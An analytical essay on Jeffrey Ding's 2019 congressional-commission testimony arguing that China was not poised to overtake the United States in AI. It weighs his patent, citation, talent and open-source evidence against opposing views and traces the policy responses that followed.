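# Jeffrey Ding's 2019 testimony that China was not about to overtake the United States in AI

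## What was Ding responding to in June 2019?

On 7 June 2019 Jeffrey Ding, a doctoral student in international relations at the University of Oxford, told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in Washington that China was not about to overtake the United States in artificial intelligence (AI). Many American commentators and some senior officials thought it was. Ding argued that they overrated China because they treated AI as a single thing, an error he called the "AI abstraction problem". He thought the United States still led in the quality of its research, in the basic software that other developers build on, and in several of the most valuable applications. He advised against hurried industrial policy. His written testimony and a transcript of the session appear in the Commission's *Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019). He was describing the position in 2019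 and gave no date by which to test his claim, although "not poised to overtake" clearly suggests a prediction about the following years.

### The Commission and its hearing

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in October 2000, through the defence authorisation act for 2001. Its twelve members work within the legislative branch but are not a committee of Congress. The Commission says its mandate is to investigate how trade and economic ties with China affect American national security, report to Congress every year, and recommend laws or executive action where it sees a need. The June hearing was its fifth in preparation for the 2019 report.

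Nine witnesses spoke that day, in three panels on AI, new materials and new energy. Commissioner Thea Lee, who co-chaired the hearing, said in her opening statement that these fields were grouped together because commercial success in such young industries could disrupt the existing American economy, and because many of the advances had military uses that might let an adversary offset superior conventional weapons. She called China's policy-driven pursuit of a decisive advantage a significant threat.

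Her co-chair, Robin Cleveland, concentrated on military-civil fusion, China's policy of linking civilian industry and research with its armed forces. China had long encouraged such links, Cleveland said, but they had deepened under President Xi Jinping. The policy was part of each of the country's major industrial plans, and since 2017 Xi had chaired the body that coordinates it. She worried that American universities and companies might be unknowingly helping the Chinese military, because research with a civilian partner could pass freely to the armed forces. The Commission had already raised concerns similar to both co-chairs' in its 2017 annual report. The chapter *China's Pursuit of Dominance in Computing, Robotics, and Biotechnology* described a whole-of-government plan for dominance in advanced technology and warned that know-how shared by American firms could reach China's military.

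The co-chairs offered less evidence for their case on AI than for their case on energy. Thea Lee said China had come to dominate the battery supply chain within two years and had more nuclear reactors under construction than any other country. On AI, she cited the Chinese government's aim of leading the world by 2030 and the troubling ways it was already using the technology. She gave no measure of how good China's AI was, which was the subject of Ding's testimony.

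### Ding's work before the hearing

Ding was the China lead at the Center for the Governance of AI, part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He was a Rhodes scholar, spoke fluent Mandarin, and had worked at the State Department and for Hong Kong's Legislative Council. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission said he had never testified to it before.

Much of his standing came from ChinAI, a weekly newsletter in which he translated Chinese writing on AI into English. It had more than 4,000 subscribers at the time of the hearing. The newsletter addressed an imbalance he had described. As The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019) summarised his argument that April, most Chinese researchers could read English and quickly got translations of nearly every major Western development, while very little was translated the other way.

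Ding (2019) wrote in *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI* that Western observers "consistently overinflate" Chinese capabilities. He attributed this partly to sensational reporting and interest groups, and partly to ignorance of what Chinese companies were doing at the technical level. His main example was Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat. Li Guofei, a respected figure among Chinese investors, had interviewed Tencent insiders and reported that departments guarded customer data as their private property. The people running WeChat's advertising algorithms could not see the WeChat team's data, and very few engineers worked solely on improving algorithms.

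Ding's fullest statement of his views before the hearing was *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), a report published in March 2018. In it he set out to correct four beliefs: that China's AI planning began with a central government plan in 2017, that the effort was top-down and monolithic, that China was winning an AI arms race, and that hardly anyone there discussed AI ethics or safety. To counter the third belief, he built an index from four drivers of AI development (hardware, data, research and algorithms, and the commercial sector). He used proxy measures to estimate each country's share of the world total for each driver, then combined the shares into a score out of 100. China scored 17 and the United States 33.

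China led only in data. Ding calculated that data would have to count for more than four times as much as each of the other drivers for the two countries' scores to be equal. He called the index a first-cut estimate, limited to proxies for which he could find reliable figures in both countries, so the exact scores deserve little weight. The calculation about data is more useful because the opposing case relied so heavily on data.

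### The "AI superpower" view

Ding cited Kai-Fu Lee's book *AI Superpowers*, published in September 2018, as his example of the view he opposed. Lee had run Google's business in China and now headed Sinovation Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in Chinese technology companies, so he had both expertise and an interest in the outcome.

He argued in IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis* that the age of discovery in AI had ended and an age of implementation had begun. Practitioners everywhere knew the main algorithms, so advantage now came from speed, execution, capital and large amounts of data, and in his view China had the edge in each. Google probably had more users than Tencent, he said, but Tencent knew more about each one, because the average Chinese internet user spent half of their time online inside WeChat.

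Kai-Fu Lee told WBUR (2018) that Americans did better research, but that the era of research was past. Stanford Engineering quoted him as saying that for most applications "you don't really need super AI experts"; he thought young engineers would be enough, and China had them. He said the last really significant breakthrough, deep learning, had come nine years earlier, and he thought the United States would struggle to keep its lead without another.

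His forecasts varied. Pressman and Chandler (2018), in *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*, took the book to mean that China would overtake the United States within a decade. According to NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the 'AI superpowers' war against the US*, he told an audience there that China could lead in business AI in as few as two years. He was also less interested in the contest than his title suggests. The second half of the book is about automation and lost jobs, and he told Knowledge at Wharton that it was "not really a race".

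Kai-Fu Lee accepted that the United States led in research, and Ding accepted that China was strong in some applications, especially facial recognition. They disagreed about whether the research lead still mattered. If the breakthroughs were over, engineers and data would probably decide the outcome, and Kai-Fu Lee's conclusion follows. If more were coming, the country with the leading researchers and the underlying software had a good chance of making them first. Ding told the Commission that fundamental research was the cornerstone of the American advantage, but he did not argue at any length that further breakthroughs were on the way.

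Ding had a better reply on data. Kai-Fu Lee counted the data WeChat collected, while the insiders in Li Guofei's essay described the data Tencent could use. A single essay about advertising at one company is weak evidence about China as a whole, but it shows that a data set can be less useful than its size suggests.

Officials were blunter than Kai-Fu Lee, who had predicted that China would overtake the United States in AI. In February 2019 President Trump signed an executive order on AI that did not name China. A day later, the Defense Department issued a strategy that described a "destabilizing" Chinese threat, according to Axios' *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley* (2019). Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Senator James Inhofe, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, told reporters that "China is ahead of us" in AI.

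Ding was not alone in his doubts. After four trips to China in the second half of 2018, Allen (2019) wrote in *Understanding China's AI Strategy* that American commentary on Chinese AI had become far removed from the facts. Allen also found that China's leaders regarded AI as critical to global power, so one could doubt the country's AI capabilities without doubting its leaders' ambition.

### The 2017 plan

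That ambition had an official text. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, with goals for three dates. Ding gave the Commission these figures:

| Date | Position sought | Output of the core AI industry | Output of related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In line with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan ($22.5 billion) | Over 1 trillion yuan ($150.8 billion) |
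| 2025 | World-leading in some AI fields | Over 400 billion yuan ($60.3 billion) | Over 5 trillion yuan ($754 billion) |
| 2030 | The world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan ($150.8 billion) | Over 10 trillion yuan ($1.5 trillion) |

The targets are for gross output, which counts an industry's sales to other industries as well as to final users, so it is larger than the industry's contribution to GDP. In his 2018 report, Ding compared the first target with a market research firm's estimate that the core industry would produce about 15 billion yuan in 2017. On that baseline, the State Council wanted a tenfold rise in three years, though Ding could not be sure it was using the same estimate. Roughly, the core industry covers technology that any industry can use, such as algorithms and chips, and the related industries cover products such as smart vehicles and robots. Ding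 warned that the line between the two was fuzzy, which makes the targets difficult to check.

In the plan, the State Council concedes that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, among other things, and that its supply of cutting-edge talent fell far short of demand (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). Planners seeking funding have a reason to emphasize shortfalls, but Ding's low estimate of China's foundations was close to what the Chinese government had published about itself two years earlier.

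The plan also calls for a new pattern of civil-military integration, with research results passing both ways between the civilian and military sectors. This confirms Cleveland's remark that the policy extended to AI. Ding did not include civil-military integration among the three main features of the plan he described to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission.

Ding began with the division of labour between Beijing and the provinces. The State Council had drawn up what he called a "wish list" of breakthroughs and applications, and local governments wrote plans and set up funds of their own. Within a year, 15 of the 31 provincial-level governments had issued AI plans, and their combined targets for 2020 came to nearly three times the national target. That total probably reflects local officials' eagerness to be seen supporting the plan more than what their industries could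 produce.

Technical standards came next. The Chinese word for "standards" occurs 24 times in the plan, almost as often as the word for "policy", and in January 2018 more than 30 academic and industry bodies produced a white paper to coordinate work on standards. Ding saw several motives for this work, including making products reliable, helping Chinese exporters, and gaining the less tangible benefits of writing the rules in a strategic field.

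The last feature was talent, which the government pursued by "gathering" and "training". National and local programmes recruited AI researchers from abroad, and the big companies opened overseas laboratories to recruit them too, Baidu in Silicon Valley and Tencent in Seattle. In China, more than fifty universities and colleges had adopted a new major in "Intelligent Science and Technology".

### The national team

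China's Ministry of Science and Technology had also chosen five companies to lead work on shared AI platforms: Baidu for autonomous driving, Alibaba for smart cities, Tencent for medical imaging, iFlytek for voice technology and SenseTime for computer vision. People called them the "national team", and an American listener might well have taken them for national champions, companies that a government subsidizes and shields from competition.

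Ding thought the comparison misleading. All five companies had established themselves before the ministry picked them, with significant foreign capital and little dependence on subsidies. They also competed with one another. Several wanted the smart-city market, and Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent were developing their own speech and face recognition to rely less on suppliers such as iFlytek and SenseTime. In a footnote, Ding allowed that iFlytek might be an exception. Its largest shareholder was China Mobile, a state-owned company, and government subsidies equalled 20 to 25 percent of its annual net income. One possible exception among five companies is significant, but it does not affect his point about rivalry.

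These companies sold abroad. In March 2018 CloudWalk, a face recognition startup, made a deal with the government of Zimbabwe that raised questions about the export of Chinese surveillance methods. The companies also bought from foreign suppliers, and this dependence worried Chinese planners. In November 2018 Tan Tieniu, a senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warned national legislators about relying on imported chips and foundational software, and reminded them of the damage that American sanctions had done to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company.

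### Would the plan work?

Ding told the Commission that, if earlier technology plans were any precedent, some aspects of China's AI strategy would under-deliver. China's semiconductor fund, started in 2014, had spent only a fraction of its $150 billion and had failed to produce advances at the technological frontier. In robotics and smart manufacturing, local governments had duplicated projects, wasted money and produced a glut of low-value goods. Ding had a similar worry about basic research, because the government had added AI to its list of science "megaprojects", and earlier megaprojects had moved money from good laboratories to politically connected ones.

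The semiconductor example is weaker than it looks. In a 2018 report, Ding had written that the fund had raised more than $20 billion towards a goal of $138 billion. The $150 billion in his testimony was therefore closer to a fundraising target than to the amount available to spend. Five years is also a short time in which to judge the results. In the same report, Ding traced Chinese biotechnology back to state programmes of the 1980s and found that they were producing results more than thirty years later, in cloning and in research on viral epidemics, even though China still contributed little to the discovery of new drug molecules.

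At most an hour earlier, Thea Lee had described the battery industry, where Chinese state support had plainly worked. Ding's examples are enough to support his claim that some aspects of the strategy would disappoint, but they can't be used to predict whether AI would turn out like semiconductors or like batteries.

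## How did Ding measure the two countries, and how strong was his evidence?

Ding concluded that China "is not poised to overtake the U.S." in AI, and that the American advantages were structural. To compare the two countries, he divided "national AI capabilities" in three ways: by what a country puts into research and gets out of it, by layer of the industry, and by branch of AI. His figures are good evidence that the United States was ahead on most of what he measured between about 2015 and 2018. They are weaker evidence about whether China was poised to overtake it, because hardly any of them show how fast the gap was changing.

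### The AI abstraction problem

In his written testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Ding complained that the term AI covered "anything from fuzzy mathematics to drone swarms". He used the phrase "AI abstraction problem" to describe how people who use the term that loosely can treat evidence about one part of AI, or about something much broader than AI, as evidence about the whole.

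His clearest example came from Congress. In September 2018 Will Hurd, a Texas Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on information technology, and Robin Kelly, its senior Democrat, published *Rise of the Machines*, a white paper warning that American leadership in AI was no longer guaranteed. Hurd and Kelly (2018) noted that the United States had spent $497 billion on research and development in 2015, that China's commitment to such funding had grown by 200 percent since 2000, and that the National Science Board expected China to move ahead by the end of 2018. They said their chart showed China's "rapidly growing investment in AI", but the figures covered research and development of every kind, not just AI.

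Ding described the white paper fairly. Witnesses from the chipmakers Nvidia and Intel had also told Hurd and Kelly that federal research funding was flat or falling behind, which supported their view that the US government should spend more. But those witnesses were talking about American budgets, and their companies sold chips to AI researchers.

Journalists made the error worse. Roll Call (2018), which covers Congress, ran the headline *China Will Close Artificial Intelligence Gap by End of 2018, Lawmakers Warn*. The Next Web (2018) reported that China would pass the United States in "AI R&D spending" that year unless the Trump administration made drastic changes. Both stories were based on a forecast of total research spending.

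### Patents and papers

Ding conceded that China led in the number of AI patent filings and papers, but he argued that their quality was lower. China's patent office had received more first filings in AI than any other since 2014, and Chinese researchers had published more AI papers than Americans since 2006.

A patent protects an invention only where it has been granted, so applicants who expect large foreign sales have a reason to file in several countries. Ding reported that only 4 percent of AI patent applications first filed in China were later filed elsewhere, against 32 percent for the United States and 40 percent for Japan. His source, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), does give the 4 percent figure in *Technology Trends 2019*, along with a range of 25 to 63 percent for all other offices. Ding also said that China came fifth for highly cited patents, which was last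 among the five offices WIPO compared.

WIPO was more careful than Ding about what these numbers meant. Chinese applicants might care more about their home market. Many of their patents were recent and had had little time to collect citations, while American patents tend to cite heavily, which raises the scores of other American patents. Filing only at home also doesn't show that an invention is poor. NTT, the Japanese telecommunications company, did over 98 percent of its AI patenting in Japan, and the US Navy filed almost exclusively in the United States. Chinese universities, which hold many of the country's AI patents, also file mostly at home.

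These explanations probably account for some of the gap, but 4 percent is far below 25. Ding also cited an econometric study by Jianwei Dang and Kazuyuki Motohashi, who estimated that government subsidies inflated China's patent counts by more than 20 percent.

To compare the countries' AI papers, Ding used *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report*, a compilation of data by Shoham, Perrault and colleagues (2018). They divided the average number of citations to each country's AI papers by the world average. On this measure, Ding put the United States 83 percent above the world average in 2016 and China 15 percent below it.

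Only the American figure is easy to confirm. In their passage on citation rates, Shoham and colleagues don't attribute the 0.85 score to China. They use it as an example of how to read the scale, saying it would mean 15 percent fewer citations than average. Ding may have read China's score off the accompanying graph or mistaken the example for a result. He also left out Shoham and colleagues' statement that the citation rate of China's authors had risen by 44 percent since 2000.

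If both scores are right, for every 100 citations to an average AI paper, a Chinese paper would get 85 and an American paper 183. China would therefore need about 2.15 papers (183 ÷ 85) for each American one to match the American citation total. In 2017 China produced 25 percent of the AI papers in Scopus, a large database of academic publications, and the United States produced 17 percent, a ratio of about 1.5. On these figures, Chinese papers received about two-thirds as many citations in total as American papers.

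The next year's data gives a quite different answer. AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019*, which came out after the hearing, put the citation rate of American authors only 40 percent above the world average. A summary on the OECD's AI website, *HAI Institute's latest AI Index Report covers 3 times as many data sets*, put the American rate about 50 percent above China's. At that rate, China needed about 1.5 papers for each American one to match the American citation total, almost exactly the ratio it had already reached in 2017. American research is unlikely to have lost so much ground in two years. A change in method may explain much of the difference, because the 2019 edition describes a comparison with papers of the same year, subject and type, which the 2018 edition does not mention.

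Averages are also a poor measure of the best work. *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, an early 2019 study by Cady and Etzioni from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, examined the most-cited tenth of each year's AI papers. The United States had 29 percent of those papers in 2018 and China 26.5 percent. The study's method of assigning papers to countries was crude (it counted an institution as American if its web address ended in .com or .edu), but this was more likely to overstate the American share than the Chinese one. The gap was smaller still at a leading conference held by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in 2018, where Shoham and colleagues recorded 268 accepted papers from the United States and 265 from China, although China had submitted more.

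Ding was therefore right that a typical American paper had more influence than a typical Chinese one. But by 2018 the two countries were nearly level in the top tenth of papers, so China's lower average didn't mean that it produced far less high-quality research. Cady and Etzioni did find the United States firmly ahead at the very top, as measured by best-paper awards.

### Money and people

Ding called government spending on AI a "very murky indicator". China's industry ministry planned to spend $950 million a year on strategic AI projects, while the US government had invested $1.1 billion in unclassified AI research in 2015. Because the Chinese figure is planned spending and the US figure is past spending, the comparison shows little more than that the sums were similar.

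Companies almost certainly spent far more. Of the 20 software and computer services companies with the largest research budgets in 2018, twelve were American, three Chinese, three Japanese and two European. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent nearly $15 billion. A Baidu executive wrote in WIPO's report that Baidu's budget was about $2 billion.

Here Ding came close to the mistake he had criticized in the House white paper. As he acknowledged in a footnote, his figures were the companies' total research budgets, and he had no figure for the part they spent on AI. A software company's total is a better guide to its AI work than a country's total is to national AI research. But the comparison shows that the United States had the larger software industry, and its lead in AI spending can only be inferred from that.

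Ding thought people might be the most valuable input. He distinguished AI practitioners, who can apply existing tools to particular problems, from AI experts, who produce leading research, and he took his numbers from three surveys. The Tencent Research Institute, part of the Chinese company Tencent, used a broad definition and put the global total at about 300,000, Celia Chen reported in the South China Morning Post. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing counted 18,232 people in China, Iris Deng reported in the same newspaper. Element AI, a Canadian company, counted only researchers with doctorates and found 22,064 worldwide, including 9,010 in the United States, according to MobileSyrup.

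| Survey | Whom it counted | China's share of world total | US share of world total | China's pool as a percentage of America's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent Research Institute, 2017 | Researchers and practitioners | 13% (39,200 people) | 26% (78,700 people) | 50% |
| Tsinghua University, 2018 | AI talent, broadly defined | 8.9% | 13.9% | About 65% |
| Element AI, 2018 | Researchers with doctorates | 2% | 41% | 5% |

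Estimates of China's talent pool therefore ranged from a twentieth the size of America's (Element AI) to about two-thirds (Tsinghua), with another putting it at half. Someone could cite real research either to alarm Congress or to reassure it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that there is no commonly accepted definition of an AI expert.

The figure of 5 percent is the least reliable. IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* explained that Element AI searched LinkedIn for people who had earned doctorates since 2015. LinkedIn was less popular in China than in the West, so the search probably missed many researchers there. The Tsinghua team also looked at top researchers separately and, according to Deng, concluded that China had a fifth as many as the United States. Ding mentioned only that China came sixth in the world on this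 measure. His description of China as "far behind" holds whether the American advantage in experts was five to one or twenty to one.

It is less clear that this advantage was structural. The World Economic Forum's *China or America* (2017), which used nearly the same figures as Tencent, linked China's shortage to education, noting that 16 of the world's top 20 universities for AI were American. But these surveys counted people by where they worked, and many of those working in America came from China. MacroPolo's *The Talent* found that researchers with undergraduate degrees from Chinese universities made up a significant part of leading research teams, and that the Chinese government and big companies hoped to bring them home. If enough of them went back, or if fewer left, the American lead in experts would shrink without any change in where the world's talent came from.

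### Startups and software

In his second comparison, Ding divided the AI industry into layers. The application layer is finished products such as smart speakers, the technology layer is the techniques inside them, and the foundation layer is the software and support that others build on. He thought most observers looked at products and startups, where China was doing well, and neglected the foundation layer.

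China's startup boom was real and recent, with more than half of the AI companies ever founded there dating from 2014 to 2016. In 2017 Chinese startups took 48 percent of the money invested in AI startups worldwide, compared with 38 percent for American ones. Deng reported that the Tsinghua team found a larger Chinese share, 60 percent, from 2013 to early 2018. Ding accepted that this growth was impressive. But investment reflects what investors expect, and a few very large deals can move the total.

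For the foundation layer, Ding looked at open-source AI software, the freely available programs that developers use to build AI systems. The main developers were in the United States for 66 percent of this software and in China for 13 percent. The figures came from a Chinese government white paper of July 2018, whose contributors included Peking University, Baidu and Huawei. The white paper called such software "an area that must be fought for in seizing global dominance in AI". The figures are persuasive because the Chinese contributors had no reason to flatter the United States, although Baidu made such software and stood to gain if the government decided to support it.

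Ding argued that companies benefit from making the tools everyone uses, even though a programmer in Shenzhen can download Google's software as easily as one in Seattle. He said these companies can recruit the best people more easily, influence technical standards and attract customers to their other products. This is his strongest argument for the word "structural", because it gives a reason for the lead to last, but he did not try to measure the benefits. The 66 percent figure also counts programs by origin and ignores how widely each is used, though one with millions of users might matter more than a hundred obscure ones.

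### Branches of AI

Ding also compared the two countries in what he called subdomains, his third comparison. China was ahead in facial recognition, with about 900 patents in 2017 against fewer than 150 in the United States. He told the commissioners that more extensive surveillance, and data sharing between the Ministry of Public Security and companies, had helped China. Chinese companies also had an advantage in processing the Chinese language because they were close to its users, although Microsoft had made substantial inroads.

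Ding gave the United States the advantage in many business uses of AI, which he attributed to corporate culture and more standardized data. He also saw a sizeable American lead in self-driving cars, which he thought could become one of the most lucrative markets. His testimony gave no figures for either claim. WIPO's patent ranking for autonomous vehicles put a Japanese company, Toyota, first, with 1,387 inventions.

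Ding used patent counts to compare the two countries in military AI. Between 2003 and 2015, the United States had more than 700 military patents with the words "autonomous" or "unmanned" in their abstracts, and China had fewer than 100. He drew a strong conclusion from these counts, writing that American innovation in military AI "laps the rest of the world".

The military patent data are probably the weakest evidence in the testimony. Patents are public, and armed forces keep much of their best work secret. The two search words would find patents for drones but miss, for example, those for software that analyses satellite images. The data also end two years before China's 2017 plan for AI. WIPO's own count of military AI patents placed South Korea second, ahead of China, which suggests that such rankings depend heavily on who chooses to file. Elsa Kania, who testified beside Ding, challenged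 him on military AI.

Ding was also inconsistent about patents. He had warned the Commission that raw counts exaggerated China's strength, yet he relied on them for both facial recognition and military AI. If subsidies and low-value filings inflate Chinese totals, China's lead in facial recognition was smaller than it looked. Correcting for this inflation would also widen the American lead in military patents, but it would not account for military secrecy.

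### Trends, computing power and language models

Almost all of Ding's numbers describe a single moment. His claim that China was "not poised to overtake" the United States is partly about how the gap between them was changing, which can only be shown with measurements from at least two moments. A country can be well ahead and still be about to lose its lead.

The trends in his own sources give different estimates of when China would catch up in AI research. If China's citation score was 0.85 in 2016 and kept rising at its average pace since 2000, about 2.3 percent a year, it would need more than thirty years to reach the American score of 1.83. But this score reflects the average paper, and China was also publishing many more papers each year. Cady and Etzioni measured each country's share of top papers, which depends on both quality and volume. They extended the trends of the previous five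 years in a straight line and projected that China would match the American share of the top 10 percent of papers in early 2020 and of the top 1 percent in 2025.

Extending a straight line is a risky way to forecast, and Cady and Etzioni warned that raw citation counts were a noisy measure. Still, Ding's conclusion needed evidence of trends, and theirs favoured his opponents. He could have replied that papers are only one output, and that open-source software showed no comparable trend. But he gave no earlier figure for software, so the Commission could not tell whether China's 13 percent was rising or falling.

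The age of the data made this worse. The citation scores were for 2016, WIPO's count of inventions ended that year, the startup figures were for 2017, and the company budgets were for 2018. Such delays are normal in these statistics and Ding could not have avoided them, but two or three years was a long time in a field where half of one country's companies were less than five years old.

He also included no measure of computing power, such as chips or data centres, in his comparison of the two countries. Training an AI system takes specialized chips, and his 2018 index had included hardware as one of its four drivers. In the testimony he mentioned only Chinese worries about imported chips. Measuring computing power would probably have strengthened his case, because China depended heavily on foreign suppliers.

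Large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text and can then perform many different tasks, are almost absent too. Ding treated language as one branch of AI among several, and in his oral statement he suggested that China might have an advantage in Chinese because it had more Chinese data. Dividing AI into branches works well as long as skill in one doesn't carry over to the others, but the divisions are much less useful when one model can translate, answer questions and write computer code. Few people advising Congress in mid-2019 had thought this through, although Shoham and colleagues had already named the "considerable improvement in natural language" as one of the most interesting developments of 2018.

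## What did he say against racing China, and how did Washington respond?

Ding argued that the United States was far enough ahead of China to choose its policies carefully, and that a fixation on supremacy could make AI more dangerous. He did not ask the United States to stop competing. The commissioners treated his evidence with respect, but their annual report that November still presented Chinese AI as a threat, and from 2022 the US government openly tried to slow China down.

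### The Foreign Affairs essay

The words "arms race" appear in Ding's written testimony only in the title of an essay he co-wrote, so that essay is the best guide to his views on racing. *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, by Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding, was published by Foreign Affairs on 16 November 2018 as a review of Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers*. It began by showing how fast the idea had spread. A Google search for "AI arms race" returned fewer than 300 results before 2016 and more than 50,000 by the time they wrote. They quoted Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who had predicted that China would catch up by 2020, pull ahead by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary, wanted Chinese advances to be a "Sputnik moment" that would inspire a national effort like the one that followed the Soviet Union's early successes in space.

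The three reviewers admired much of Kai-Fu Lee's book, including its account of how Chinese technology companies compete and its warnings about lost jobs. They disagreed mainly with his claim that the age of discovery was over. They replied that the concepts behind deep learning were decades old, and that later researchers had made it work through a series of small and medium-sized innovations rather than a single breakthrough. Those innovations were still coming. If so, laboratories that did fundamental research would keep finding things that product-minded entrepreneurs could not. Ding needed this argument for his June 2019 testimony, but he left most of it out.

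The reviewers pointed out that a data set is mostly useful for answering questions about that data set. Chinese companies' records might help them predict which news stories Chinese readers would like, but it was far from clear how they would affect the military balance, which was policymakers' concern. The reviewers also thought Kai-Fu Lee was too impressed by state funding. The semiconductor fund that Ding later cited to the Commission had invested only $12 billion, while Samsung had spent nearly $27 billion on its chip business in 2017 alone.

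Ding gave the Commission no figures for two of his claims, that the United States led in many business uses of AI and in self-driving cars. The essay by Zwetsloot and colleagues credited both claims to Kai-Fu Lee, and Ding repeated them in his testimony in almost the same words. His source was therefore probably Lee, the author he was arguing against. That makes the claims a little more credible, because Lee generally favoured China in his comparisons.

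The reviewers opposed racing on safety grounds. They wrote that a return to a Cold War mindset might lead Americans to put accident-prone weapons into service too early or spread dangerous capabilities unintentionally, leaving themselves less secure. They gave no example of an AI weapon already rushed into use, so their concern was plausible but unproven. They also supported several competitive policies, including more money for basic research and measures against illicit technology transfer.

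The two main claims, that China was behind and that racing was dangerous, are independent. Two evenly matched countries might have more reason to fear a race than a leader and a follower. A country that is ahead may also choose to race if it decides that this is the best time to press its advantage.

### Patience and the Sputnik precedent

In his opening statement to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Ding said that because the United States was ahead in AI and could stay ahead, it should take a "very deliberate approach" instead of a hasty one. He was particularly wary of industrial policy, which he said often backfired.

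Commissioner Michael McDevitt, who remembered the Sputnik launch of 1957, asked whether the American response to it held any lessons. Ding thought the main lesson was about misjudgement. Citing the historian Walter McDougall, he said the United States could have launched a satellite first and that Americans had perhaps overestimated Soviet technology. Although the Soviet Union was ahead in one visible achievement, the United States had the more durable innovation system. He added that the American reaction may have raised the risk of miscalculation and war.

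But the same reaction produced the Advanced Research Projects Agency, the forerunner of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Ding acknowledged this and counted DARPA among America's current advantages in AI. So his own example shows that an exaggerated fear can lead to a good investment as well as a dangerous one. He also thought the post-Sputnik method, in which military research produced civilian products, would have to change because the armed forces now needed to borrow from commercial companies.

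Elsa Kania, not Ding, raised the danger of an arms race at the hearing. Kania studied Chinese military innovation at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. She said AI mostly improves existing weapons, which makes the military balance hard to measure, and that each side's armed forces tended to assume the worst about the other. Her argument is stronger than one about hype because it would apply even if journalists and politicians described Chinese AI accurately.

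Thea Lee asked whether Americans would recognize the moment for greater concern before it was too late. Ding suggested watching research and commercial use separately. In research, scores on standard tests could jump suddenly, as they had when deep neural networks transformed image recognition. In business, the sign might be a new industry, such as fully fledged self-driving cars. He also warned that general-purpose technologies take a long time to have their full effect, about 80 years for the steam engine and perhaps 40 for electricity. Helen Toner, director of strategy at the Georgetown research centre CSET, doubted there would be a clear turning point. She expected AI to resemble earlier software, which had changed society enormously through steady investment.

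Neither answer gave the commissioners a threshold at which patience should end. This was a gap in Ding's advice, because he had justified going slowly by citing a U.S. lead that might not last.

### The three recommendations

Ding's first proposal was that Congress should get better at assessing technology, for instance by reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science until Congress stopped funding the office in 1995. Thea Lee called funding for the office "really important". In 2019, House appropriators approved $6 million to restart it, but the final spending law left the money out.

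He also wanted the government to build up American industry instead of concentrating on blocking Chinese investment. He gave the example of the "valley of death", where promising research fails to become a product that sells. When Commissioner Andreas Borgeas asked for specific reforms, Ding endorsed Joshua Israel's proposal for a Defense Department loan programme to support risky startups, modelled on one at the Department of Energy. He also suggested that companies, universities and hospitals share research and data, for example to find drugs for brain disorders.

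The loan idea came closest to becoming policy. The Defense Department created an Office of Strategic Capital in December 2022, and a year later Congress gave it the power to lend to companies working on technologies important to defence. Congress had also set aside about $52 billion for American chip manufacturing and research in August 2022. This was industrial policy on a scale Ding had warned against, although it also invested in American strength, as he had advised.

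His last recommendation was to worry less about supremacy over China and more about accidents and "emergent effects", meaning behaviour that a system's designers did not foresee. He said this would be good for competition too, because accidents would reduce public trust in the technology. Toner gave the technical reason for concern, saying that AI systems were generally unreliable and easy to attack, and that the usual methods of proving software safe did not suit them. She hoped that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would work out how to tell when a system was ready for uses in which failure could kill people.

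Much of that work did begin. NIST published voluntary guidance on managing AI risks in January 2023, and the Biden administration announced an AI Safety Institute within the agency that November. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Many other people had pressed for these measures, and for the loan office, so crediting them to Ding would be a mistake.

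### What the commissioners asked

James Talent, a former Republican senator, began by asking whether Ding and Kania disagreed about military AI, since Ding had put the United States far ahead and Kania had described a Chinese military that was moving quickly. Both said not necessarily. Kania explained that Chinese military research was often too opaque to appear in patents and publications, and that the balance depended on the time frame. In 10 or 20 years, she said, China could have a major advantage in talent.

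Ding deferred to Kania on the Chinese military but defended his patent count as one of the few hard measures available. He said secret weapons often contain patented components, so patents reveal something about them. He added that the United States had experience using drones in the field. But when Talent asked whether he was "just noting one particular metric", Ding agreed, and said military AI was obviously a big deal. This was a much more modest position than his written testimony had taken. Toner tried to reconcile her colleagues by saying that Ding studied what China could do now and Kania what it hoped to do. Kania replied that China had already achieved some results, such as using machine learning to analyse satellite data.

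Talent also worried that China would let Americans develop the basic technology and then steal it. Toner thought AI differed from technologies such as rocket fuel, where a researcher could take a formula home and use it. Researchers worldwide used TensorFlow and PyTorch, the AI software released by Google and Facebook, which gave the two companies an advantage that nobody could steal. Most AI research was freely available online anyway. She was much more concerned about immigration delays, which she called "a self-inflicted wound" because they kept out excellent researchers who wanted to work in the United States. CSET's *Supporting U.S. Strategic Competitiveness in AI* lists immigration reform and standard setting as the subjects of her policy recommendations.

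Michael Wessel, another commissioner, thought the danger of theft was even greater because the valuable things in AI were data and algorithms stored on vulnerable computers. Ding accepted the need for better cybersecurity but questioned how much China's larger data sets were worth. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, had driven many of its miles in simulation. If simulated data became more important, he said, a country could make up for a shortage of users with computing power. This was a good point, which makes it more surprising that he left computing power out of his comparison of the two countries.

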